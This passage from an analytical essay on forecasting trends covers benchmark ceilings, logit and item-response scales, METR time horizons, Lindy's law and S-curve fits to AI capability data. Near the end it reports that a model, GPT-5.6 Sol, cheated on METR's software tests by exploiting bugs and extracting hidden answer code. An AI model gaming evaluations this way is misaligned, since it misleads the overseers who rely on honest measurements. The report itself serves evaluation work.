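When a trend approaches a limit, a forecaster can always say that a new technology will take over. Critics object that this excuses any extrapolation, because nobody can describe an invention before it exists. The history of leakage supports them. Research on a better insulating layer for transistors began in the mid-1990s, and Intel sold the first chips that used it in 2007. According to the forum post on chip forecasts, the problem was easy to foresee, but the solution took years of unpredictable tinkering. The new layer stopped current from leaking through the insulation, but current still leaked through switched-off transistors, which kept voltages from falling.

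Defenders of such extrapolations reply that a long record of replacement is evidence. If engineers have replaced the leading technology four times in a row, it would be odd to assume that they will fail the fifth time. For someone who knows only that record, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 5/6 chance that the next replacement succeeds and a 5/8 chance that the next three all do. A record of this length therefore supports a short extrapolation much better than a long one. Even these figures are probably too high, because people tend to cite functions that are famous for their long records. The airspeed record had also risen through several generations of engines before it stopped rising.

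Clock speed first flattened in the mid-1980s, then grew again after manufacturers switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses much less power. A forecaster who saw it flatten again in 2005 could reasonably have expected another such change, but after two decades none has restored the old growth. Over the same period, the same well-funded industry and its engineers kept transistor density rising with new designs, such as transistors shaped like upright fins.

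A history of new technologies replacing old ones is better evidence that a trend will continue if the forecaster knows what caused the replacements. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* cites Moore's view that his law drove chip makers to invest heavily to keep up with the pace it predicted. As long as customers pay for more transistors, that race gives companies a reason to look for the next technology. But because the trend depends on this investment, it could end for financial reasons before it reaches any physical limit.

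A new technology that already works can still be slow to replace the old one. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click* describes research by Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner, who found that the speed of replacement depends on the other products and services around both technologies. For example, programmers had to rewrite many programs before those programs gained much from multicore chips.

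A claim that a new technology will take over can be tested if it specifies the technology, its present level and the date by which it has to take over. In the example with three technologies, the total in year 20 is 70 if the third is on time and 60 if it is ten years late, a difference that noisy data could hide. But the third technology's own output is 9.9 if it is on time and 0.1 if it is late.

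## Measures that have a ceiling of their own

A forecaster who looks for a ceiling in the causes of a trend still depends on how the trend is measured. If the scale has a maximum, the chart goes flat when scores reach it, whether or not the causes of growth have run out. This happens often with tests of AI systems, because most scores are percentages and the systems improve quickly. Other measures distort growth in the opposite direction and make small gains look large.

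### An S-curve made by the test

Suppose an AI system's ability in mathematics rises by exactly one unit a year. Its expected score on a test is a logistic function of the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty:

score = 1/(1 + e^(-(ability - difficulty)))

The table gives its scores on one test and on a second test that is three units harder.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty of the first test | Score on the first test | Score on the harder test |
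|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -2 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2 | -1 | 27% | 2% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 50% |

On the first test, the score follows an S-curve with an inflection point in year 3 and a ceiling of 100%. Both come from the test alone, since ability grew by the same amount every year. On the harder test, the score barely rises for three years and then climbs rapidly, but this take-off is also produced by the test and doesn't reflect faster growth in ability.

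Calculating the logit, ln(score/(1 - score)), undoes the distortion and turns the first test's scores back into -2, -1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. But near the ends of the scale, the logit depends on very few questions. On a test with 43 questions, going from 21 to 22 correct answers raises it by 0.09, while going from 41 to 42 raises it by 0.72, and getting all 43 right makes it infinite.

Guessing and faulty questions change the range of possible scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that random guesses score 25% on four-option questions, and that errors in a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) can hold scores below 100%. The research institute Epoch AI corrected for both in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), using this formula for one of its measures:

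corrected score = (raw score - guessing rate)/(highest possible score - guessing rate)

If guessing gives 25% and the highest possible score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50% after correction. The correction requires knowing the highest possible score. If nobody has noticed that 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect system will stay at 95% and its logit will flatten too.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5% to saturation

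Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. At its launch in July 2025, the best score on its 50 problems was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. After 14 months, it could no longer measure whether a later system was better.

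The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) presents a corrected set from June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. An error in the answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, so part of the rise may come from more accurate marking.

In the extreme case that 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were impossible to score on, the highest possible score would have been 58%, and a score of 5% would have meant solving about 9% of the sound problems. Scores would still have risen from 9% to 97.6%, so the correction can't explain most of the improvement. But if Epoch AI had kept the old set in this case, scores would have stopped at 58%, and many people would probably have concluded that AI had reached its limit in mathematics. An exact comparison would require running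 the 2025 systems on the corrected problems.

Early results on a new benchmark are also a poor guide to its difficulty. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues thought they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most systems still scored close to zero on them. Like early data on an S-curve, such scores are little help in predicting when the steep rise will begin.

### One scale for systems and tests

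Schools face the same problem when pupils take exams of different difficulty. Item-response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies it to AI by treating systems as the pupils and tasks as the questions. In the three-parameter version, the probability that a system of ability θ solves a task is

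c + (1 - c)/(1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

Here b is the task's difficulty and c is the chance of success by guessing. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability near b. The two-parameter version leaves out guessing, so a system whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The Rasch model also leaves out guessing, and it gives every task the same discrimination.

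The method can compare systems that never took the same test. Suppose system A scores 50% on an easy test and system B scores 50% on a hard one. A third system, C, scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. With a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, C's ability is two units above the difficulty of the easy test and one unit below that of the hard one. The hard test is therefore three units harder, and B is three units more able than A. The scale has no top, because testers can always add a harder test and link it to the others in this way.

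The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the two-parameter version to whole benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a system's expected score on a benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(-s(C - D)))

where C is the system's ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is its slope. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores, with a range of uncertainty for each. It sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a value of 150. To qualify, a system needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, where a benchmark distinguishes well between systems. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41.

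A benchmark's slope determines how fast progress on it looks, so the same gain in ability can look like a breakthrough on one benchmark and slow progress on another. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, but about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the index has no maximum, and a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This equivalence depends on the logistic formula. If someone stretched the upper part of the scale and reshaped the curves to match, every predicted score would stay the same, but recent progress would look faster. Any claim that progress has sped up or slowed down therefore depends on the formula too. For example, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that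 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own version of the index. That figure is meaningful only if a point at the top of that index represents as much progress as a point lower down.

A single number also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four abilities, partly because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI. If one skill stops improving while others keep improving, a combined index may show only a mild slowdown.

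### Human working time as a scale

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in hours of human work. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

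ln(P/(1 - P)) = α - β × log2(t)

P is the chance of success and t is the human time. α describes how well the system does on short tasks, and β describes how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At P = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β). The formula treats human time as a measure of difficulty and assumes that each doubling of that time makes a task harder for the system by the same amount.

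To find t, METR pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically had about four attempts, and that METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks with no valid measurement.

A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A system with that horizon doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do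 them in parallel.

METR's time horizon has no maximum, but the tasks METR uses limit how high it can be measured. In 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The system had solved some of the hardest tasks, so it had too few failures to set an upper limit. A percentage score would have flattened at this point, whereas the time horizon became very uncertain.

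Changing the tasks also changes the results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a larger set of tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

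The time horizon and the capability index give the same progress different shapes. Ho and colleagues found that

time horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C - 4.58)

fits the data fairly well, where C is ability on the original scale from which Epoch AI developed the ECI. The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (C = 1.60) and 3 hours for GPT-5 (C = 2.65). Since C is in the exponent, a steady rise in C is an exponential rise in the time horizon. Whether AI progress is linear or exponential therefore has no answer until someone names the scale.

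### How small gains in reliability become large gains in length

A system can get much better at long tasks while hardly improving at single steps. Suppose a task has H steps, each succeeds with probability p, and one error ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is p^H. Setting this to 50% and taking logarithms gives

H = ln 0.5/ln p

H is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999, so raising accuracy by less than one percentage point increases the length tenfold. For small error rates, H is close to 0.693/(1 - p), so halving the error rate doubles the length.

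*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests with short tasks can make progress seem to slow when it hasn't. The table shows the accuracy needed for task length to keep quadrupling.

| Length at 50% success (steps) | Accuracy needed per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 84.1% |
| 16 | 95.8% |
| 64 | 98.9% |
| 256 | 99.7% |
| 1,024 | 99.93% |

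The left column grows exponentially, while the right column levels off like a saturated benchmark. Which column matters depends on the use. Someone who asks single questions will hardly notice the last few improvements, but someone who wants to delegate a long project will, and will probably also want more than a 50% chance of success. At p = 0.999, a system can do 693 steps with a 50% chance of no error, but only 10 with a 99% chance.

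Length can also reach a plateau. If one step in a thousand always fails, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous, the 50% length cannot exceed 693 steps, however much the system improves in other ways.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success and that systems never correct their errors. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple task. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models nearly always got the first step right. But by turn 15, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that would not have happened until turn 69.

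Part of the reason was that errors led to more errors. When Sinha and colleagues inserted false totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. This happened even with larger models, but not with models that reasoned before answering. In a version with many steps in a single turn, GPT-5 managed over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If accuracy were constant, those lengths would correspond to 99.97% and 99.84% per step, a difference a short test could easily miss.

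Self-correction has the opposite effect. A system that makes an error in one step out of 100 but corrects nine errors out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it can do about 693 steps with a 50% chance of success, instead of 69. Programmers' tools make many errors easy to catch, which may be one reason time horizons have grown quickly on software tasks. The formula explains how task length can grow exponentially, but it can't be used to predict how long error rates will keep falling.

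### Where human time stops tracking difficulty

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI system increases as much between tasks that take a person 3 minutes and 30 minutes as between tasks that take 30 minutes and 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They let difficulty for AI rise with human time along a flexible curve, and the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for AI.

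A small improvement can therefore take a system through the whole range. On METR's chart, going from a 4-minute time horizon to a 15-minute one changed the chance of success on tasks of any length much less than other jumps did. Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same gain in ability.

The flexible curve also better predicted results on tasks it had not been fitted to. Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted results on each group from the other four. The flexible curve beat the standard formula on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the two curves were almost the same, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest values.

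They don't dispute the exponential rise. They also calculated each system's ability on a Rasch scale, which doesn't convert ability into human time. After they shifted and stretched this scale to fit METR's chart, the two matched almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's line therefore seems to track ability well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

The result matters most for longer tasks. METR's tasks in this study went up to about 30 hours of human work, and nobody knows how quickly difficulty for AI rises beyond that. If it rises steeply between a week and a month of human work, time horizons will seem to level off in that range even if ability keeps growing steadily, whereas if it barely rises, time horizons will jump.

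### Checking a claimed plateau

When someone says that AI has stopped improving, a forecaster can check whether the plateau also appears on a harder test, on another scale and in a practical outcome. Current systems must score somewhere in the middle on the harder test, because scores also stay flat when a test is far too hard. For example, on a 43-question version of the harder test in this section's first table, systems would answer about zero, one and two questions correctly in the first three years. If newer systems beat older ones on a suitable test, the plateau was due to the limits of the old test.

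Counting errors instead of correct answers puts the same results on another scale. A rise from 99% to 99.9% correct looks flat, but it removes nine-tenths of the errors. Claims of faster progress also need checking on more than one measure. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics scores, but none on WeirdML V2, which allows five attempts and no external tools. The difference may be real, since developers have concentrated on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before the suspected change, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

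Practical outcomes are the hardest to measure, and the evidence for AI is mixed. METR found that AI performance is substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Newsroom America reports that AI systems designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of real research tasks that AI completes at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted. This is evidence against treating the benchmark trend as a trend in useful work, but not evidence of a plateau, because the length still grew. It also covers only one company over a few months.

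Practical measures can have ceilings too. Nobody can spend more than 24 hours a day on a medium, and an attitude questionnaire has a highest possible answer. Outcomes can also lag behind ability while companies reorganise their work. If scores rise on several suitable tests while an outcome stays flat, the forecaster should look for other limits on the outcome before concluding that ability has levelled off.

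## How long to expect a trend to last when its causes are unknown

When forecasters can measure a trend but can't explain it, they can't check whether its causes are nearing a limit. The trend's age may then be the only evidence of how long it will last. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for forecasting from age alone. Under the popular version, Lindy's law, something of unknown lifespan has a median remaining life equal to its present age.

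### Gott's argument

Gott thought of the rule in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. In *A grim reckoning* (1997), he recalls telling a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of standing for between 2.7 and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. He published the reasoning in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle is the assumption that an observer's position, in this case in time, is not special.

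Gott assumes that people can observe a thing only between its beginning and its end, and that nothing ties the observer's moment to either one, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that span. The chance that less than a fraction x of the thing's life has passed is then x. For example, there is a 50% chance that less than half has passed and a 10% chance that less than a tenth has.

Suppose the thing is T years old. It will last at least r more years if its total life is at least T + r, which means that no more than T/(T + r) of its life has passed. The chance of that is

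T/(T + r)

For the Wall, this gave a 75% chance of at least 2.7 more years, a 25% chance of at least 24 more years, and therefore a 50% chance of a figure between the two. Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007), a critical blog post, gives the general formula: the remaining life lies between a and b times the present age with probability 1/(a + 1) - 1/(b + 1). Gott usually sets a to 1/39 and b to 39, which gives a probability of 95%.

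### A median of seven years and an infinite mean

A trend of age T has a 50% chance of lasting another T years, so its median remaining life equals its present age. The mean is infinite because the chance of survival falls so slowly. A seven-year-old trend has a 9% chance of lasting 70 more years and a 1% chance of lasting about 700 more. Its mean remaining life is 32 years if we count only the next 700 years and 97 years if we count the next seven million, and it keeps growing as the period gets longer.

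People often state Lindy's law in terms of averages, which hides this difference. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long alien technologies might stay detectable, uses a version in which life expectancy is proportional to age and derives a family of distributions from it, including Gott's. If the mean remaining life equals the present age T, the chance of lasting at least r more years is (T/(T + r))², and the median remaining life of a seven-year-old trend is only 2.9 years.

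### Alexander's forecast for AI

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied Lindy's law to AI. He asks readers to imagine a geyser with a sign saying when it last erupted. If the sign says 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is improbable, because it would mean they had arrived at the very end of a long wait. Gott's formula puts the chance at about one in 877 million. If the sign says ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely, and the formula puts the chance at about 86%.

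Alexander dates the current era of AI progress to 2019, which made it seven years old. The trend then has a 7/(7 + 2), or 78%, chance of lasting at least two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner. He writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but his 22% figure assumes that seven years is the median remaining time. If seven years were the mean, the chance of the trend ending within two years would be 40%.

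He offers this as a default for people who don't trust detailed models of AI progress, and admits he doesn't know what the assumed distribution means for AI. He argues that anyone confident that AI will never reach some worrying level should either present a model of what drives progress or explain why they don't accept Lindy's law as the default.

This is a good reply to someone who is sure that progress is about to stop, since the rule gives a seven-year-old trend only a 12.5% chance of ending within a year. But it is a weaker reply to someone who thinks progress could well stop within a decade, because the rule puts that chance at 59%.

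### When did the trend begin?

The forecast depends heavily on the start date, and Alexander calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. One could also start in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, or in 2024, when some measures of AI capability began to rise faster.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of at least 2 more years | Chance of at least 10 more years |
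|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 17% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 78% | 41% |
| 2012 | 14 years | 87.5% | 58% |

Alexander says the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape equals the time since its last change, which favours counting from the latest date. If growth sped up in 2024, the count starts then, and the chance of another change within two years is 50% instead of 22%.

An acceleration makes a trend look more fragile because the faster pace has a shorter history. Starting the trend in 2024 gives the chance that AI keeps improving at its current pace, while starting it in 2019 or 2012 gives the chance that AI keeps improving at a broadly similar pace. A forecaster who combines the fast recent growth rate with the longer history will be too confident that the fast rate will last.

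### Caves's critique

The physicist Carlton Caves accepts that a random visitor has an even chance of arriving in the first half of a thing's life. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objects that this holds only while the visitor doesn't know the thing's age. Once the age is known, the forecast should come from how long things of that kind last. The forecaster discards all lifespans shorter than the present age and rescales the rest:

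chance of at least r more years = S(T + r)/S(T)

Here S(t) is the probability, judged in advance, that such a thing lasts at least t years. A timer that always runs for 30 minutes has ten minutes left after 20, but Gott's rule would give a one-in-three chance that it stops sooner. The rule would also give a woman on her 50th birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

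The general formula reduces to Gott's rule only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, which means that half of the things that reach any given age survive to twice that age. Caves considers this reasonable only when nobody can identify a time scale, such as a human lifespan or the length of a career. When nobody can, he agrees that Gott's rule is the best available.

To test Gott's confidence in the rule, Caves listed 24 dogs owned by people in his department. For each of the six that were more than ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, but Gott declined. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that all six dogs had died, so Caves would have won every bet.

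Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replies that the rule applies to a random dog or to all 24 together, but not to the oldest six, because those are chosen for their age. He expected his 95% range to be right for at least 22 of the 24. He also reports a test on the 313 heads of state and government in office on 27 May 1993, the day his *Nature* paper appeared. The range was right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case undecided.

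That test shows that the date wasn't special for the leaders as a group, but it is weak evidence about a leader whose time in office is already known. The 95% range is also extremely wide, with an upper end 1,521 times its lower end. Caves suggests looking at the long lifespans that are likely under the rule. When he checked in November 1999, the musical *Cats* had run for 6,263 days in New York, so under the rule it had a one-in-five chance of running for at least another 68.6 years. By Gott's own figures, it closed about nine months later.

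Caves's objection is stronger for a forecaster with a single trend of known age. The dog example shows that a rule can be right about a whole group but wrong about the members of a given age. The rule overestimates how much longer old dogs will live and underestimates it for puppies, and these errors can cancel out in the group's success rate.

### Why age can still be evidence

Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, find faults in Gott's argument but defend its main insight, that greater age often makes a longer future more likely. For example, suppose each trend has its own constant yearly rate of ending, unknown to the forecaster. Trends with high rates mostly end early, so one that has survived for many years probably has a low rate.

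Gott's formula follows exactly, without assuming a random observer, if the forecaster starts by treating every possible rate at which the trend could end as equally likely. The chance of surviving T years at rate λ is e^(-λT). Integrating this over all rates gives 1/T, so the chance of surviving r more years is 1/(T + r) divided by 1/T, which is T/(T + r).

If the forecaster knows the rate, age doesn't improve the forecast. Caves gives the example of an excited atom that decays after 20 minutes on average. An atom excited 15 minutes ago has a 5% chance of lasting another hour, the same as one excited just now. Gott's rule would give the 15-minute-old atom a 20% chance.

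The choice between these models often matters little for short forecasts. Suppose a seven-year-old trend is known to end at a constant rate of one in seven per year. It has a 75% chance of lasting two more years, compared with 78% under Gott's rule. Its chance of lasting 28 more years is 2% at the constant rate and 20% under Gott's rule. But if the known rate is one in three per year, the chance of lasting two more years falls to 51%.

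### The moment at which people ask

Gott's rule also assumes that people ask about a thing's future at a random moment in its life. Gott says he wouldn't use it at a friend's wedding to forecast the marriage, because guests come to see its beginning. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams (2012), a blog about interstellar travel, similarly objects to using the rule for spaceflight, because people's reasons for asking where they are in its history depend on where they are.

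The forecast can depend heavily on when people ask about a trend. If they asked only in the second half of its life, perhaps because they had begun to notice problems, the median remaining life of a seven-year-old trend would be 2.3 years. If they asked only in the first half, while it was new and exciting, the median would be 21 years. Debate about AI progress intensifies after both impressive and disappointing new systems, so it isn't clear which way to adjust the forecast.

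A partial remedy is to set the forecast date in advance, as Gott did with the world leaders by using his paper's publication date. A forecaster could review a list of trends every January, whether or not they were in the news. However, the list would still include only trends that had lasted long enough for someone to notice them.

### When knowledge should replace the rule

Knowledge about a thing often matters more than its age. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) point out that people might expect a man of 75 to live several more years but would not expect a man of 96 to live much longer. The same method of prediction gives a different answer for films because their revenues follow a different distribution from lifespans, so a film that has earned a lot may well earn much more.

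Gott agrees that statistics on similar cases can give narrower forecasts. On the day his paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been US president for 127 days.

| Information used | 95% range for Clinton's remaining days in office |
|---|---|
| Time already in office | 3 to 4,953 |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 |
| Earlier presidents and constitutional rules | 226 to 2,796 |

Clinton left after another 2,795 days, one day before the end of the narrowest range. All three forecasts were right, but the last was the most useful, because the two-term limit made a much longer presidency very unlikely.

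Farmer and Lafond's study of costs is the nearest thing to such statistics for technology trends. Their extrapolations from six years of data showed no detectable bias up to 11 years ahead. Gott's rule gives a six-year-old trend only a 35% chance of lasting another 11 years, so steady technological improvement may be more durable than the rule implies. The comparison is rough, because many of those trends were already older than six years and the study left out technologies whose costs had not fallen.

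Alexander notes that AI forecasters understand data centres and their costs fairly well, but don't know how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data or why larger models keep improving. A forecaster could use a causal model for the parts they understand and Lindy's law only for the rest.

### Dates, not levels

The rule works better for dates than for levels. An S-curve is seldom halfway up at a random moment, but time passes evenly. Sandberg and colleagues therefore accept that the rule can apply to the date of the inflection point if the forecaster knows when the growth began. They advise caution, citing both of Caves's papers.

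For an exponential trend, confusing duration with level leads to large errors. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year for seven years and is now 128 times its starting level. Applying the rule to duration gives a median of seven more years, and so another 128-fold rise, but applying it to the level gives a median ceiling of only twice the current level, which the trend would reach in a year.

Long forecasts of fast trends can also become absurd. If AI time horizons doubled every four months for another seven years, they would grow about two-million-fold, and a 16-hour time horizon would become nearly 17,000 years of full-time work. A forecaster who thinks this has less than a 50% chance of happening is using knowledge about time horizons that the rule leaves out.

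### A forecast for reaching a month of work

The rule is more useful for judging whether a trend will last long enough to reach a particular level. Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours, about the longest METR could measure reliably in 2026, and that time horizons double every four months, close to the recent pace. Reaching a time horizon of one month of full-time work, or about 167 hours, would take log2(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings, which is 13.5 months (1.13 years).

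If the current pace is 2.5 years old, the chance that it lasts another 1.13 years is 2.5/(2.5 + 1.13), or 69%. If it is seven years old, the chance is 86%. The lower figure fits better if the four-month doubling time dates only from the acceleration in 2024. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 28 months, and the chances that the pace lasts that long are 52% and 75%.

The other 31% is the chance that growth changes pace before AI reaches a month of work. AI could still get there after the change, depending on how large the change is and when it comes.

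| When the pace changes | Time horizon by then | Arrival if growth halves | Arrival if growth falls to a quarter | If growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 16 hours | 27 months | 54 months | Never |
| In 6 months | 45 hours | 21 months | 36 months | Never |
| In 12 months | 128 hours | 15 months | 18 months | Never |

If the growth rate halved today, the doubling time would lengthen from four months to eight, and AI would reach the 167-hour threshold in 27 months instead of 13.5, provided the slower pace continued. Only a much larger slowdown, or a ceiling below 167 hours, would keep AI from reaching the threshold for many years.

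Gott's rule doesn't show which kind of change to expect. If half of all changes stopped growth completely and the rest halved its rate, the 2.5-year-old trend would have about an 84% chance of eventually reaching the threshold, ignoring any later changes. A change could also bring the date forward, as the 2024 acceleration would have done for a forecast made in 2023.

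## Which curve fits measured AI capability

The forecast for month-long tasks assumed that AI time horizons would double every four months until something changed. In 2026 two research groups reached opposite conclusions about how growth had changed. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and found that its inflection point had already passed. Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures and found that progress had sped up on three of the measures.

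### METR's time-horizon series

METR's series begins in 2019 with GPT-2, which had a time horizon of about 2 seconds. GPT-4 reached about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but the line's slope depends on where the data begin. The table shows the doubling times that METR (2026) calculated before and after it enlarged its task set in January 2026, with 95% ranges where METR gives them.

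| Data used | Old set (170 tasks) | New set (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the three oldest models, so the new figure for the whole period uses their old values. A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 13-fold in two years, while one that doubles every 89 days grows almost 300-fold.

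Doubling times get shorter as the starting date moves later. A logistic curve would show the opposite, because its proportional growth rate falls from the start. But some of the apparent speed-up may come from the task-length scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The best systems crossed that range in 2024, and it accounts for almost half of the doublings between 4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

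On 3 March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty on extreme values in curve fitting, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to about 12. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

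Cheating made the next measurement almost meaningless. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. According to The Decoder, the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the attempts that involved cheating, and METR trusts neither figure.

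METR has since relied more on other tests. Its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks chosen to show whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

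### An S-curve with its inflection point in June 2025

METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to the series. It sees no sign of slowing, and small changes in early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. The second reason is sound, as the simulated data in earlier sections showed. The first reason doesn't show that a logistic curve fits badly, because one with a very high ceiling is almost identical to an exponential over the years observed.

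METR's original paper mentioned a logistic fit with an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's old-set values for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released on 19 November 2025. They adjusted the ceiling, growth rate and inflection date to minimise the squared error in the time horizon itself. The best curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. They read the gains since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, as the nearly straight middle of an S-curve.

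The fitted curve's ceiling is twice its level at the inflection date. In METR's old set, o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, had 109. If the curve's level at the inflection date is between these values, it levels off at roughly 190 to 220 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had already reached 173 minutes, so under this fit the time horizon could grow only about 10 to 25% more.

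Early S-curve fits tend to be biased toward putting the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. An inflection point five months before the last observation matches this bias.

### Why the S-curve had the smallest error

Ge and colleagues compared several curves by their mean squared error, which is in squared minutes. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error | What the fit optimised |
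|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes | Squared error in minutes |
| Base and reasoning components, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes | Probability of the task results |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
| Base and reasoning components, both flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes | Probability of the task results |
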